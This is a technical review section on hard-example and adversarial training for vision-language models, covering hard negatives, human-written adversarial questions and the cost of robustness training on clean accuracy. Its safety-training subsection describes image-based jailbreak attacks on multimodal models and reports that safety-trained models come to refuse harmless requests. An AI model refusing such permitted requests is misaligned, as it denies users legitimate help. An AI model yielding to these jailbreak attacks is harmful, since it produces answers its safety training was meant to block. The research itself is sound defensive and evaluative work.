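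A shift in topics is not always harmful, because a model may need more practice at counting. If counting questions make up 10% of the original data but 25% of the buffer, a developer can keep the hard cases and correct the shift by giving each counting question in the buffer a weight of 0.10/0.25 = 0.4 and every other question a weight of 0.90/0.75 = 1.2. Reserving a fixed number of places in the buffer for each topic has a similar effect.

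Reweighting examples can correct for valid ones that appear too often, such as hard counting questions about ordinary photographs, but it can't fix unrealistic images or wrong labels. An image with decoding artefacts may resemble nothing the model will see in use, so the model may learn about the artefacts instead of the objects. A better decoder or separate normalisation for attacked images may help. A wrong label trains the model to give a wrong answer however common the topic is, and only a validity check or a new label can fix it.

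### The hardest negative in the batch

Early work on matching images with captions gained from training on the hardest cases. *VSE++* (2017) replaced the usual loss over all wrong captions and images with a loss on the worst of each:

$$L=\max_{c'}\,[\alpha+s(i,c')-s(i,c)]_+ +\max_{i'}\,[\alpha+s(i',c)-s(i,c)]_+$$

Here s is the similarity between an image i and a caption c, c′ and i′ are a wrong caption and a wrong image from the same batch, α is a margin, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The thesis *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) reports improvements over the best earlier methods on the MS-COCO dataset of 8.8 percent for finding captions and 11.3 percent for finding images, measured by how often the top result is correct. The method also fine-tuned the image encoder and used augmented data, so hard negatives do not account for all of the improvement.

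The hardest negative caption in a random batch is often not very hard. For a photo of a little girl in pink with her face in a blue tube, *VSE++* gives the hard negative "Blond boy jumping onto deck", which has little in common with the photo except a child.

*FaceNet* (2015), a face recognition system, avoided training on the very hardest cases. Its training compares an anchor photo with another photo of the same person and with a photo of a different person, called the negative. Searching the whole training set for the hardest comparisons would mostly find mislabelled and badly taken photos. Even within a batch, choosing the hardest negatives could make the network collapse early in training and give every face the same embedding.

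Collapse, in which the network maps all faces to one point, can lower the training loss. The loss for one comparison is $[d_{\text{same}}-d_{\text{different}}+\alpha]_+$, where d is the squared distance from the anchor and α is the margin. Suppose the same person's photo is at 0.5 and the margin is 0.2. If a different person's photo is at 0.3, the loss is 0.4, and collapse reduces it to 0.2 because both distances become zero. If the different person's photo is at 0.6, the loss is only 0.1, and collapse would raise it to 0.2. *FaceNet* trained on these "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the correct match but still inside the margin.

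Batch size may explain why others succeeded with the hardest negatives, because the hardest negative in a small batch is much easier than the hardest among several thousand. *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022) contrasts the collapse in FaceNet, which used batches of thousands, with results from Hermans, Beyer and Leibe, who used batches of 72 and found that the hardest negatives worked best.

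### Captions that change without becoming wrong

CLIP can usually pick the right caption in a batch from a few keywords, so it learns little about which adjective belongs to which noun. NegCLIP, from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, fine-tunes CLIP on hard negatives made by reordering the words in captions. Such training raises scores on tests with similar wrong captions, but those tests don't include altered captions that are still correct.

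*The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) added a hard positive, a slightly altered caption with the same meaning, to 56,191 test cases. For the caption "the crouched cat and the open door", the wrong caption, or hard negative, is "the open cat and the crouched door", and the hard positive is "the open door and the crouched cat". Other hard positives replace a word or phrase, such as "next to" with "near". A model passes the original test if it ranks the original caption above the wrong one, and the extended test if it ranks both correct captions above the wrong one. Brittleness is the share of cases in which the wrong caption ranks between the two correct ones.

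| Model | Replaced words: original test (%) | Extended test (%) | Brittleness (%) | Swapped words: original test (%) | Extended test (%) | Brittleness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 | 60.5 | 49.6 | 21.7 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 21.5 | 70.9 | 56.7 | 26.4 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 44.5 | 39.9 | 72.4 | 61.6 | 20.8 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 | 72.0 | 61.1 | 21.6 |
| Kamath, negatives only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 | 74.3 | 60.5 | 25.1 |
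| Kamath, negatives and positives | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 | 73.2 | 61.1 | 22.9 |

Guessing would give 50 percent on the original test and 33.3 percent on the extended one, and people scored at least 97 percent on both. SVLC and DAC-LLM are other versions of CLIP fine-tuned on hard negatives. DAC-LLM's lead over CLIP on replaced words shrinks from 26 points to 2 when the test includes hard positives. NegCLIP keeps 5 points of its 7-point lead, so it did learn something useful from hard negatives. Brittleness rose in only 10 of the 14 comparisons that Kamath and colleagues made with earlier fine-tuned models, although they write that it rose in almost all cases.

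For one picture of brown grass, a model fine-tuned on hard negatives gave "brown grass" a similarity of 0.152, "blue grass" 0.143 and "chestnut grass" 0.134. The model had learned to give altered captions lower scores in general, even when, like "chestnut grass", they kept the original meaning. Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which every altered caption was wrong. A model could therefore lower its loss by detecting the alteration without checking whether the meaning had changed. Each label was correct, but altered captions were wrong far more often in the training data than in ordinary language.

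Their remedy was to train on both hard positives and hard negatives. For each of 591,753 captions, a language model wrote one hard positive and a separate program made one hard negative. Compared with training on the negatives alone, this raised accuracy on the extended test by 2.3 points for replaced words and 0.6 for swapped words, but lowered accuracy on the original test by 4.9 and 1.1 points, respectively. Training on positives with only swapped words did little for replaced words, and vice versa, so the training data would need to cover each kind of harmless change.

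Training on hard positives alone didn't work either. It reduced accuracy on the original test for replaced words to 58.5 percent, below CLIP's 61.6, because the model had seen only alterations that didn't matter. UniGame's buffer has the same imbalance. Every stored image keeps its original answer, so training rewards the model for ignoring whatever the attack changed. The model could learn to overlook real changes too, such as a green train turned black. Adding altered images with answers updated to match might prevent this, but Su and colleagues did not test it.

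### Hard negatives in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods control the wrong captions more carefully or add more correct ones. *Decoupled Global-Local Alignment for Improving Compositional Understanding* (2025) used a language model to write 2.07 million hard negatives, with prompts meant to prevent it from writing hard positives by mistake. CLIC, the method in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025), joins two images and trains on four correct captions and one hard negative for the combined image. *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) teaches CLIP to place paraphrases close together. Replacing 10 to 20 percent of the paraphrases with unrelated captions lowered performance by only 1.2 to 2.0 percent, so this use of correct captions still works when some of the data are bad.

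*No Hard Negatives Required* (Pham, Hoffmann et al., 2026) compares many of these models on SugarCrepe, which pairs one correct caption with one wrong one, and SugarCrepe++, where two correct captions must both score higher than the wrong one.

| Model | Replaced words: SugarCrepe (%) | SugarCrepe++ (%) | Swapped words: SugarCrepe (%) | SugarCrepe++ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 62.7 | 45.7 |
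| NegCLIP | 85.0 | 69.1 | 75.3 | 53.4 |
| CE-CLIP | 87.0 | 56.5 | 74.9 | 34.3 |
| DAC-LLM | 89.5 | 53.7 | 74.6 | 32.2 |
| CLIC | 85.8 | 76.6 | 72.5 | 59.0 |
| SigLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 85.6 | 73.5 | 69.7 | 49.8 |
| C²LIP | 88.3 | 79.7 | 73.1 | 55.2 |

CE-CLIP and DAC-LLM, both trained on hard negatives, beat CLIP on SugarCrepe but score more than ten points below it on SugarCrepe++. This confirms the 2024 finding on a different benchmark. However, CLIC also uses hard negatives and does well on both benchmarks, which suggests that the problem is training on too few correct variations.

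C²LIP, the method of Pham and colleagues, matches images with short phrases from their captions, such as "a red couch", and uses no hard negatives. Many pictures contain a couch and something red, so the model has to learn that the couch itself is red. C²LIP beats SigLIP with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data by 6.2 and 5.4 points on SugarCrepe++. Ordinary captions can therefore supply difficult distinctions without a selection step that changes the mix of training data.

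Training on altered captions does little to help a model match altered images to their captions. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) made 1,776 pairs of synthetic images that differ by one edit, such as a red tin turned blue, which changes 8 percent of pixels on average. A model passes if both correct image-caption pairs score higher than both mismatched ones, which would happen by chance 16.7 percent of the time. NegCLIP, which was trained on altered captions, passed 7.0 percent. Delisle and Perona contrast this with 7.8 percent for a CLIP model that had different training data and a finer-grained image encoder. The CLIP model of NegCLIP's own size passed 4.4 percent, so hard negatives brought a small gain. All 22 models of this type scored below chance, so most of the weakness does not come from hard-negative training.

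### Questions written to fool a model

People can also search for a model's failures. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised experiment in which people wrote text questions about Wikipedia passages. Some saw a model's answers as they worked and earned a 15-cent bonus for every question it got wrong. Others wrote without a model.

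The design includes a control that UniGame lacks. It compares three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions about each passage. The first set contains questions that fooled the model BERT, the second contains randomly chosen questions from the same adversarial writers, and the third contains randomly chosen questions from the ordinary writers. The table gives results for RoBERTa, a different language model, as simple averages of the published percentages of exactly correct answers. The existing data are 23,100 questions from an earlier dataset.

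| Training questions | Three adversarial test sets (%) | Twelve other test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writers | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Adversarial writers, random | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Adversarial writers, only those that fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Existing data alone | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Existing data and ordinary | 28.7 | 47.7 |
| Existing data and adversarial, random | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Existing data and adversarial, only those that fooled BERT | 36.9 | 42.2 |

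Training on questions that people wrote to fool a model raised accuracy on other adversarial tests by about 9 points and lowered it elsewhere by about 1. Keeping only the successful attacks brought no further gain on adversarial tests and lowered accuracy elsewhere by more than 4 points. Even when mixed with the existing data, the successful attacks led to lower scores than training on the existing data alone.

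This is the strongest evidence in the section against a buffer that accepts only failures. However, it comes from text, and the question writers had tried to fool a model other than RoBERTa. Wrong labels may also have caused some of the damage, because selecting for failure tends to pick mislabelled questions and other workers checked only about a fifth of them.

The topics shifted much as the formula predicts. In the evaluation sets of 1,130 questions, those beginning with "when" made up 13 percent of questions from ordinary writers and 4 percent of questions that fooled BERT. Adversarial writers also asked more questions that needed numerical reasoning. That helped on DROP, a test with many such questions, where RoBERTa scored 34.1 percent after training on the successful attacks and 24.4 percent after training on ordinary questions. A shift towards hard topics can help where users ask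 about those topics.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that adversarial collection needs more time. Writers produced sentences that did or did not follow from one of ten paragraphs. They worked without a model, against a fixed model, or against a model that trained on the new examples after each of 20 rounds. Experts wrote a separate test set of about 1,000 examples without trying to fool any model.

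Ordinary examples gave the best results over the first four rounds, but the updated model's examples gave better results by the end. Training on them reached 84.4 percent accuracy, with 26 percent fewer errors than training on ordinary examples, which implies about 79 percent accuracy for ordinary examples. People scored 93.2 percent. The adversarial examples were more varied in wording and contained fewer accidental clues. A classifier that saw only the new sentence, without the paragraph, guessed the label correctly for 69.7 percent of adversarial examples and 75.4 percent of ordinary ones.

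This result conflicts less with the randomised experiment than it seems to. Wallace and colleagues trained on every example whose label passed a check by at least three people, including examples that had failed to fool the model, so their data resemble the random adversarial questions more than the ones that fooled the model. The test also used the same ten paragraphs as training. On two outside test sets, all the methods did about as well as the model from before the experiment. Many rounds can improve coverage of a chosen area, but here they did not make the model more reliable outside it.

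### Adversarial questions about images

*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) applied this kind of collection to questions about images to build the AdVQA dataset. Writers tried to come up with questions that the winning model from the 2020 VQA Challenge would answer incorrectly. Two other people checked each claimed failure, and a third settled disagreements. These checks confirmed 28,522 of the 33,074 claimed failures. The table compares the types of question in AdVQA's test set with those in VQAv2.

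| Question type | VQAv2 (%) | AdVQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 38.4 | 17.9 |
| Number | 12.3 | 41.9 |
| Other | 49.3 | 40.2 |

The share of number questions in AdVQA is more than three times that in VQAv2, so a score on AdVQA, including UniGame's, depends much more on number questions than a score on VQAv2 does. If a training mix were one-third questions in AdVQA's proportions and two-thirds VQAv2, number questions would make up 22 percent of it. The shift comes from the question writers as well as from filtering, because writers who discover that a model can't count will ask it more counting questions.

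Many of the failures were also specific to one copy of the model. The copy that the writers attacked scored 10.3 percent on AdVQA, while another with the same architecture but a different random starting point scored 26.6 percent. Sheng and colleagues note that they selected the second copy's checkpoint using AdVQA's validation set, which may explain part of the difference. A buffer that ranks examples by one model's current loss is likely to collect examples that expose such chance weaknesses along with general ones.

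Fine-tuning on the 5,123 validation questions raised VisualBERT's accuracy on AdVQA from 28.7 to 33.1 percent and ViLBERT's from 27.4 to 32.9. Without VQAv2 results after this training, it is unclear whether the models lost accuracy on other questions. Adversarial training with computed perturbations did not help on AdVQA. The large version of VILLA, which adds such training to the UNITER model, scored 25.8 percent, against UNITER's 26.9.

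Recent work mostly treats human-written attacks as a way to test models. The survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes AdVQA's approach as valuable because people can write new questions as models improve and can find failures that automatic attacks miss. Checking human-written questions takes effort. For an unrelated text dataset also called ADVQA, *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) reports that expert editing and filtering reduced 399 questions to 182. In robotics, *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025) has a second person disturb the operator during a demonstration, which makes the recordings more varied without selecting for a model's failures.

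*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that language models are vulnerable to rephrased or translated harmful requests partly because their training sets are small and fixed. It proposes instead using a generative model to sample varied prompts that could lead to a given harmful response. The aim is to match the whole distribution of harmful requests, not just the hardest part.

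## What hard-example training costs on ordinary inputs

A model that trains on its own failures may get worse at tasks the training didn't cover. In April 2026, Luo and colleagues published the widest check of this for UniGame, using TorchUMM to test it on generation, understanding and image editing. The check is only partly independent, because three of its nine authors also worked on UniGame.

### UniGame under a common protocol

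TorchUMM runs every model with the same preprocessing, settings and scoring. Luo and colleagues applied UniGame to Janus-Pro and to Bagel, a unified model that can also edit images. The fine-tuned versions received ordinary supervised training without attacks.

| Benchmark | Bagel | Bagel, fine-tuned | Bagel, UniGame | Janus-Pro | Janus-Pro, fine-tuned | Janus-Pro, UniGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
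| GenEval (%) | 78.8 | 78.0 | 85.8 | 78.9 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| DPG-Bench (%) | 84.1 | 83.0 | 65.8 | 83.7 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| WISE (0 to 1) | 0.399 | 0.227 | 0.403 | 0.381 | 0.370 | 0.373 |
| MMMU (%) | 51.9 | 52.6 | 52.4 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 40.9 |
| MMBench (%) | 84.3 | 82.0 | 84.3 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 69.8 |
| MM-Vet (0 to 100) | 65.9 | 61.2 | 60.7 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 32.4 |

UniGame raised Bagel's GenEval score from 78.81 to 85.8 but lowered its DPG-Bench score from 84.11 to 65.77. GenEval uses short prompts about a few objects, unlike DPG-Bench. About four fifths of the GenEval gain came from two of its six categories: positioning objects, where accuracy rose from 51 to 72 percent, and giving each object its own colour, where it rose from 62 to 76 percent. Luo and colleagues interpret this as specialisation, in which the model loses fine detail as it gets better at composition.

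That explanation fits the two scores, but other results complicate it. RecA, the reconstruction method, raised Bagel's scores on both benchmarks, so one doesn't have to fall when the other rises. UniGame also barely changed Bagel's image editing, where visual quality went from 7.04 to 6.98 out of 10, so a general decline in picture quality is unlikely. Ordinary fine-tuning had a similar but even larger effect on another model, TokenFlow, whose DPG-Bench score fell from 71.3 to 22.2 while GenEval hardly moved. A collapse on long prompts can therefore happen without any adversarial examples. An evaluation error is also possible, since the paper has conflicting figures elsewhere. It lists RecA's score on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, as 51.6 in one table and 72.8 in another. The paper doesn't give DPG-Bench scores by category, which would help locate the problem.

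The loss on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions about images, can mostly be explained by fine-tuning itself. UniGame lowered Bagel's score from 65.9 to 60.7, but ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 61.2. MM-Vet has 218 questions, so the half-point difference equals about one question. On WISE and MMBench, UniGame preserved Bagel's abilities better than ordinary fine-tuning did. This could be because of the attack images, or because UniGame changes only small adapters. Luo and colleagues don't report enough about the training settings to tell.

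UniGame barely changed Janus-Pro's scores. MMMU rose from 40.7 to 40.9 percent, a difference of two questions out of 900, and MMBench fell from 69.9 to 69.8 percent. Su and colleagues had reported larger gains, from 41.0 to 43.8 percent on MMMU and from 79.2 to 83.2 percent on MMBench. Part of the disagreement must come from the protocols, because the MMBench scores before UniGame training already differ by 9.3 points, more than twice the disputed gain.

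Different protocols could also make a gain disappear. If training taught Janus-Pro to reply with only the letter of its choice, a strict scoring program would record an improvement and a lenient one would not. Luo and colleagues may also have used different training settings. Neither paper has enough detail to determine the cause, but a gain of 3 or 4 points that disappears under another protocol is not yet dependable.

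TorchUMM includes no run of UniGame without the buffer, and Su and colleagues compared versions with and without it only on VQAv2. So Bagel's drop on long prompts could come from the decoded images, the replay of hard ones, the adapters or some combination.

### TeCoA and FARE

Researchers have measured the clean-accuracy cost of adversarial training more thoroughly in CLIP-type encoders. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) credits TeCoA, from 2023, as the first method to make such models more robust on classification tasks they were not trained for. TeCoA attacks labelled photographs from ImageNet and trains the image encoder to match each attacked photo with a text such as "This is a photo of a dog". The training problem is

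$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{\exp(s_y)}{\sum_k\exp(s_k)}\Big]$$

where $s_k$ is the cosine similarity between the attacked image and the text for class k, and y is the correct class.

FARE, from 2024, needs no labels. Its attack moves an image's embedding as far as possible from where the original encoder placed the clean image, and training moves it back:

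$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\phi_\theta(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $\phi_\theta$ is the encoder in training and $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is a frozen copy of the original.

A made-up example with two-dimensional embeddings shows why FARE preserves more than TeCoA. Suppose the text "dog" sits at (1, 0), and photos of two different breeds sit at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). TeCoA's loss falls if both photos move to (1, 0), because their similarity to "dog" rises from 0.8 to 1. The embeddings then no longer distinguish the breeds, and no term in the loss penalizes this. Under FARE, the same move adds a squared distance of 0.40 to the loss for each photo. Preserving the original embeddings also matters for LLaVA, because its language model was trained on them and may misinterpret the output of an encoder that has changed.

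*Finetune Like You Pretrain* compares the methods on 14 classification datasets and measures robust accuracy using AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255. Its own method, AdvFLYP, replaces class labels with a million image-caption pairs from the web and uses CLIP's original contrastive loss.

| Image encoder | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0 | 0.1 |
| TeCoA | 51.4 | 32.2 |
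| FARE | 59.5 | 21.0 |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3 | 34.9 |
| AdvFLYP, matching embeddings | 57.5 | 35.0 |
| AdvFLYP, matching embeddings and outputs | 55.8 | 37.7 |

FARE lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy, compared with TeCoA's 10.7, but it was also much less robust. This comparison alone doesn't show that matching embeddings is better, since FARE may have changed the encoder less. The AdvFLYP rows are more convincing because the data and the main loss stay the same. Adding a penalty on changes in the embeddings raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points without lowering robust accuracy. This penalty, which differs slightly from FARE's, keeps the embedding of an attacked image close to both the current encoder's embedding of the clean image and the original encoder's embedding of the attacked image.

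The benefit may depend on the training data. Earlier researchers who trained on ImageNet labels found that a penalty on embeddings improved neither kind of accuracy. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* attributes the difference to web data, whose noisy captions distort the embeddings more and so leave more for the penalty to correct.

### AdPO in LLaVA

Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, tried to reduce the cost further by training the encoder together with a language model. They adapted direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. For each ImageNet photo, a small model describes the clean image, giving the preferred answer $y_w$, and then the attacked image x′, giving the rejected answer $y_l$. Training lowers

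$$-\log\sigma\Big(\kappa\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\kappa\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x')}\Big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for a frozen copy, σ is the sigmoid function and κ is a constant. The first fraction rewards the model for continuing to describe clean images as it did before. A second loss raises the probability of the clean description when the model sees the attacked image. Only the image encoder changes, and the team then put it into LLaVA.

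The table gives results for LLaVA with different encoders. The attacks had a budget of 2/255. VQAv2 and TextVQA scores are accuracies, and COCO scores measure how closely the model's captions match human-written ones.

| Encoder | VQAv2 clean | VQAv2 attacked | TextVQA clean | TextVQA attacked | COCO clean | COCO attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5 | 2.9 | 37.1 | 0.5 | 115.5 | 4.0 |
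| TeCoA | 66.9 | 33.8 | 24.1 | 12.1 | 98.4 | 44.2 |
| FARE | 71.7 | 34.9 | 31.9 | 14.7 | 109.9 | 53.6 |
| AdPO | 73.6 | 52.3 | 35.5 | 24.2 | 115.3 | 68.9 |

TeCoA lost about 10 percent of its original score on VQAv2 but 35 percent on TextVQA, whose questions are about writing in images. This fits the explanation above, because an encoder can learn to match a class label like "dog" without preserving the letters on a sign. FARE lost less on both, and AdPO came within 2 points of the original encoder on every clean test. Each test used only 500 images, so AdPO's 0.9-point loss on VQAv2 could be due to chance, but its lead under attack is far too large to be.

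TeCoA, FARE, AdvFLYP and AdPO attack every training image and select none for hardness. Their weaker performance on clean inputs is therefore an effect of adversarial training in general. UniGame leaves the image encoder frozen, so it may affect performance on clean inputs differently.

One AdPO experiment bears on how much emphasis to give hard cases. AdPO's second loss, on descriptions of attacked images, multiplies each token's loss by the probability p that the model gives that token, so the tokens the model finds hardest get the least weight. With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to a token's raw score is about ten times as large at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.9. With the extra factor, it is about a ninth as large. When Liu, Gui and colleagues removed the factor, clean accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 73.6 to 70.0 percent and accuracy under attack fell from 52.3 to 41.1 percent.

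This suggests that emphasising the hardest parts of an answer can harm both kinds of accuracy. But removing the factor also makes the second loss larger relative to the first, which could have the same effect. The experiment also concerns tokens within an answer, so it is only weak evidence about which images to keep in a buffer.

### Safety training and harmless requests

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which creates another possible cost: the model may also refuse harmless ones. Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Aware DPO*, fine-tuned two versions of LLaVA on 200 harmful requests with images and 500 ordinary examples. (They abbreviate their method to ADPO, but it is unrelated to AdPO.)

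Training has two stages. In the first, PGD alters each image to make a harmful answer more likely, and the model learns to give a safe answer anyway. The loss also includes the ordinary examples, weighted by α. The second stage uses DPO, with the first-stage model as the frozen reference. It again trains on attacked images, teaching the model to favor safe answers over harmful ones. The published loss for this stage includes no ordinary examples.

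In the table, attack success is the share of harmful requests that the model answers when an attacker optimises a separate image for each request. The other columns measure usefulness. MMStar consists of multiple-choice questions, OCRBench tests reading, and MM-Vet and LLaVABench score open-ended answers.

| Training | Attack success (%) | MMStar | OCRBench | MM-Vet | LLaVABench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
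| LLaVA-1.5, original | 84.0 | 32.7 | 202 | 29.9 | 59.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, ordinary DPO | 33.0 | 33.9 | 198 | 28.9 | 54.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, adversary-aware DPO | 0.5 | 33.7 | 184 | 24.2 | 48.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6, original | 48.5 | 37.9 | 500 | 43.1 | 66.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6, ordinary DPO | 7.0 | 38.1 | 489 | 38.3 | 59.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6, adversary-aware DPO | 0.0 | 36.9 | 433 | 37.6 | 50.9 |

Ordinary DPO accounts for nearly half of the loss on LLaVABench in both models, so safety training reduces usefulness even without attacks. The adversarial stages account for the rest, and for most of the loss on OCRBench. On MM-Vet, most of the loss comes from the adversarial stages in LLaVA-1.5 but from ordinary DPO in LLaVA-1.6. LLaVABench has only 60 questions, but the losses there are large and occur in both models.

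The ordinary examples did not prevent these losses. LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score fell to 23.3 when the reference model was trained adversarially and the DPO stage used no attacks, but to 28.9 when only the DPO stage used attacks. The larger loss came with reference training, the stage that includes ordinary data. Five hundred examples may be too few, or their weight may be too low.

Weng and colleagues suspect that the model became too cautious. They measured a false harm rate, the share of harmless MM-Vet questions that the model treats as harmful, but report it only as a curve. They chose the value of α at which this curve crossed the curve for attack success. The two curves have separate vertical axes, so the crossing point depends partly on how the axes are scaled. They don't report how much the false harm rate rose between the original model and the finished one.

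Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, mixed in much more ordinary data. Their method, ProEAT, takes 520 harmful questions, adds a misleading suffix to each, and pairs them with attacked images. It trains the language model and the connector between image encoder and language model on these attacks together with examples from the model's original training data. The weight of each part follows a running average of its recent loss:

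$$w_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{M_{\text{ordinary}}}{M_{\text{ordinary}}+M_{\text{attack}}},\qquad w_{\text{attack}}=1-w_{\text{ordinary}}$$

If the averages are 1.0 for ordinary data and 3.0 for attacks, the attacks get 75 percent of the weight. Once the model has learned to refuse them and their average falls to 0.2, they get 17 percent. This rule gives more weight to whichever part is currently harder, so the weight on ordinary data rises if the model starts to forget it. UniGame's β is fixed, so it doesn't adjust to protect against forgetting.

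After training, accuracy on ordinary LLaVA-Bench questions rose from 54.5 to 57.7 percent for LLaVA, but fell from 55.4 to 54.7 percent for Bunny, a smaller model, and from 65.0 to 61.5 percent for mPLUG-Owl2. The main results understate Bunny's loss in accuracy because they combine its accuracy after one epoch with attack success rates of 0 to 1 percent, which it reached only from the second epoch onwards. After one epoch, one type of attack still succeeded 17 percent of the time. Bunny's accuracy fell further to 52.7 percent after two epochs and 51.3 percent after three.

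The wording of the refusals also affected accuracy. LLaVA's accuracy was 50.5 percent when it was trained to answer every attack with the same sentence, beginning "I'm sorry, but I can't", and 57.7 percent when it was trained on varied refusals written by GPT-4. Lu and colleagues report that the model trained on the fixed sentence often used it on legitimate questions, but they don't measure how often. A fixed refusal is easy to learn because the model can lower its loss by making one sentence more probable whatever the request. R2D2 also trains towards a fixed refusal, so it may carry the same risk.

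Neither safety method ranks its attacks by hardness or keeps a buffer. Judging by Weng and colleagues' comparison with ordinary DPO, part of the drop in performance on ordinary inputs comes from adversarial training. Lu and colleagues have no version trained on the same data without attacks, so the drop in their experiments could come from safety training in general.

### Measurements that reveal a cost early

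An average over ordinary tasks can hide a large loss on one of them. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, TeCoA lowered clean accuracy by 5 points on STL10, a set of common objects, and by 28 points on photographs of food. FARE's average loss was small, but it lost 10 points on satellite images. Testing on the training dataset can show a gain when accuracy on other images falls. PMG-AFT, a successor to TeCoA that also trains on ImageNet, raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.8 to 61.7 percent but lowered it from 33.3 to 21.5 percent on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings.

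For a model like UniGame, useful test categories would include counting, colour, position, reading text, and questions whose correct answer is "no". Asking the same questions at every checkpoint makes small losses easier to detect. If 40 of the 500 answers in a category change from right to wrong and 20 change from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5, so the loss is probably real. A copy fine-tuned on clean data for the same number of steps should serve as a control, tested on the same questions.

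Tests of generation need both short and long prompts, since GenEval alone would have made Bagel's training look like a clear success. Tests of understanding need open-ended questions as well as multiple-choice ones, since adversary-aware DPO raised LLaVA-1.5's MMStar score by a point but lowered its LLaVABench score by 11. Neither 2025 paper on safety training reports how often the model refuses harmless requests. This could be measured with a fixed set of such requests, including some that mention weapons or medicines, and the refusal rate must be reported for the model before training as well as after.

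Testing on attacks not used in training shows whether a model that lost clean accuracy became more robust. TGA-ZSR, another method for CLIP, lowered average clean accuracy from 62.0 to 53.3 percent. The model appeared robust under PGD, with 37.9 percent accuracy, but its accuracy was only 0.07 percent under AutoAttack with the same budget. Neither UniGame's own results nor TorchUMM's include a test on new attacks. Such tests can also guide early stopping. Bunny's third epoch lowered accuracy by another 1.4 points without reducing attack success rates any further than the second had.
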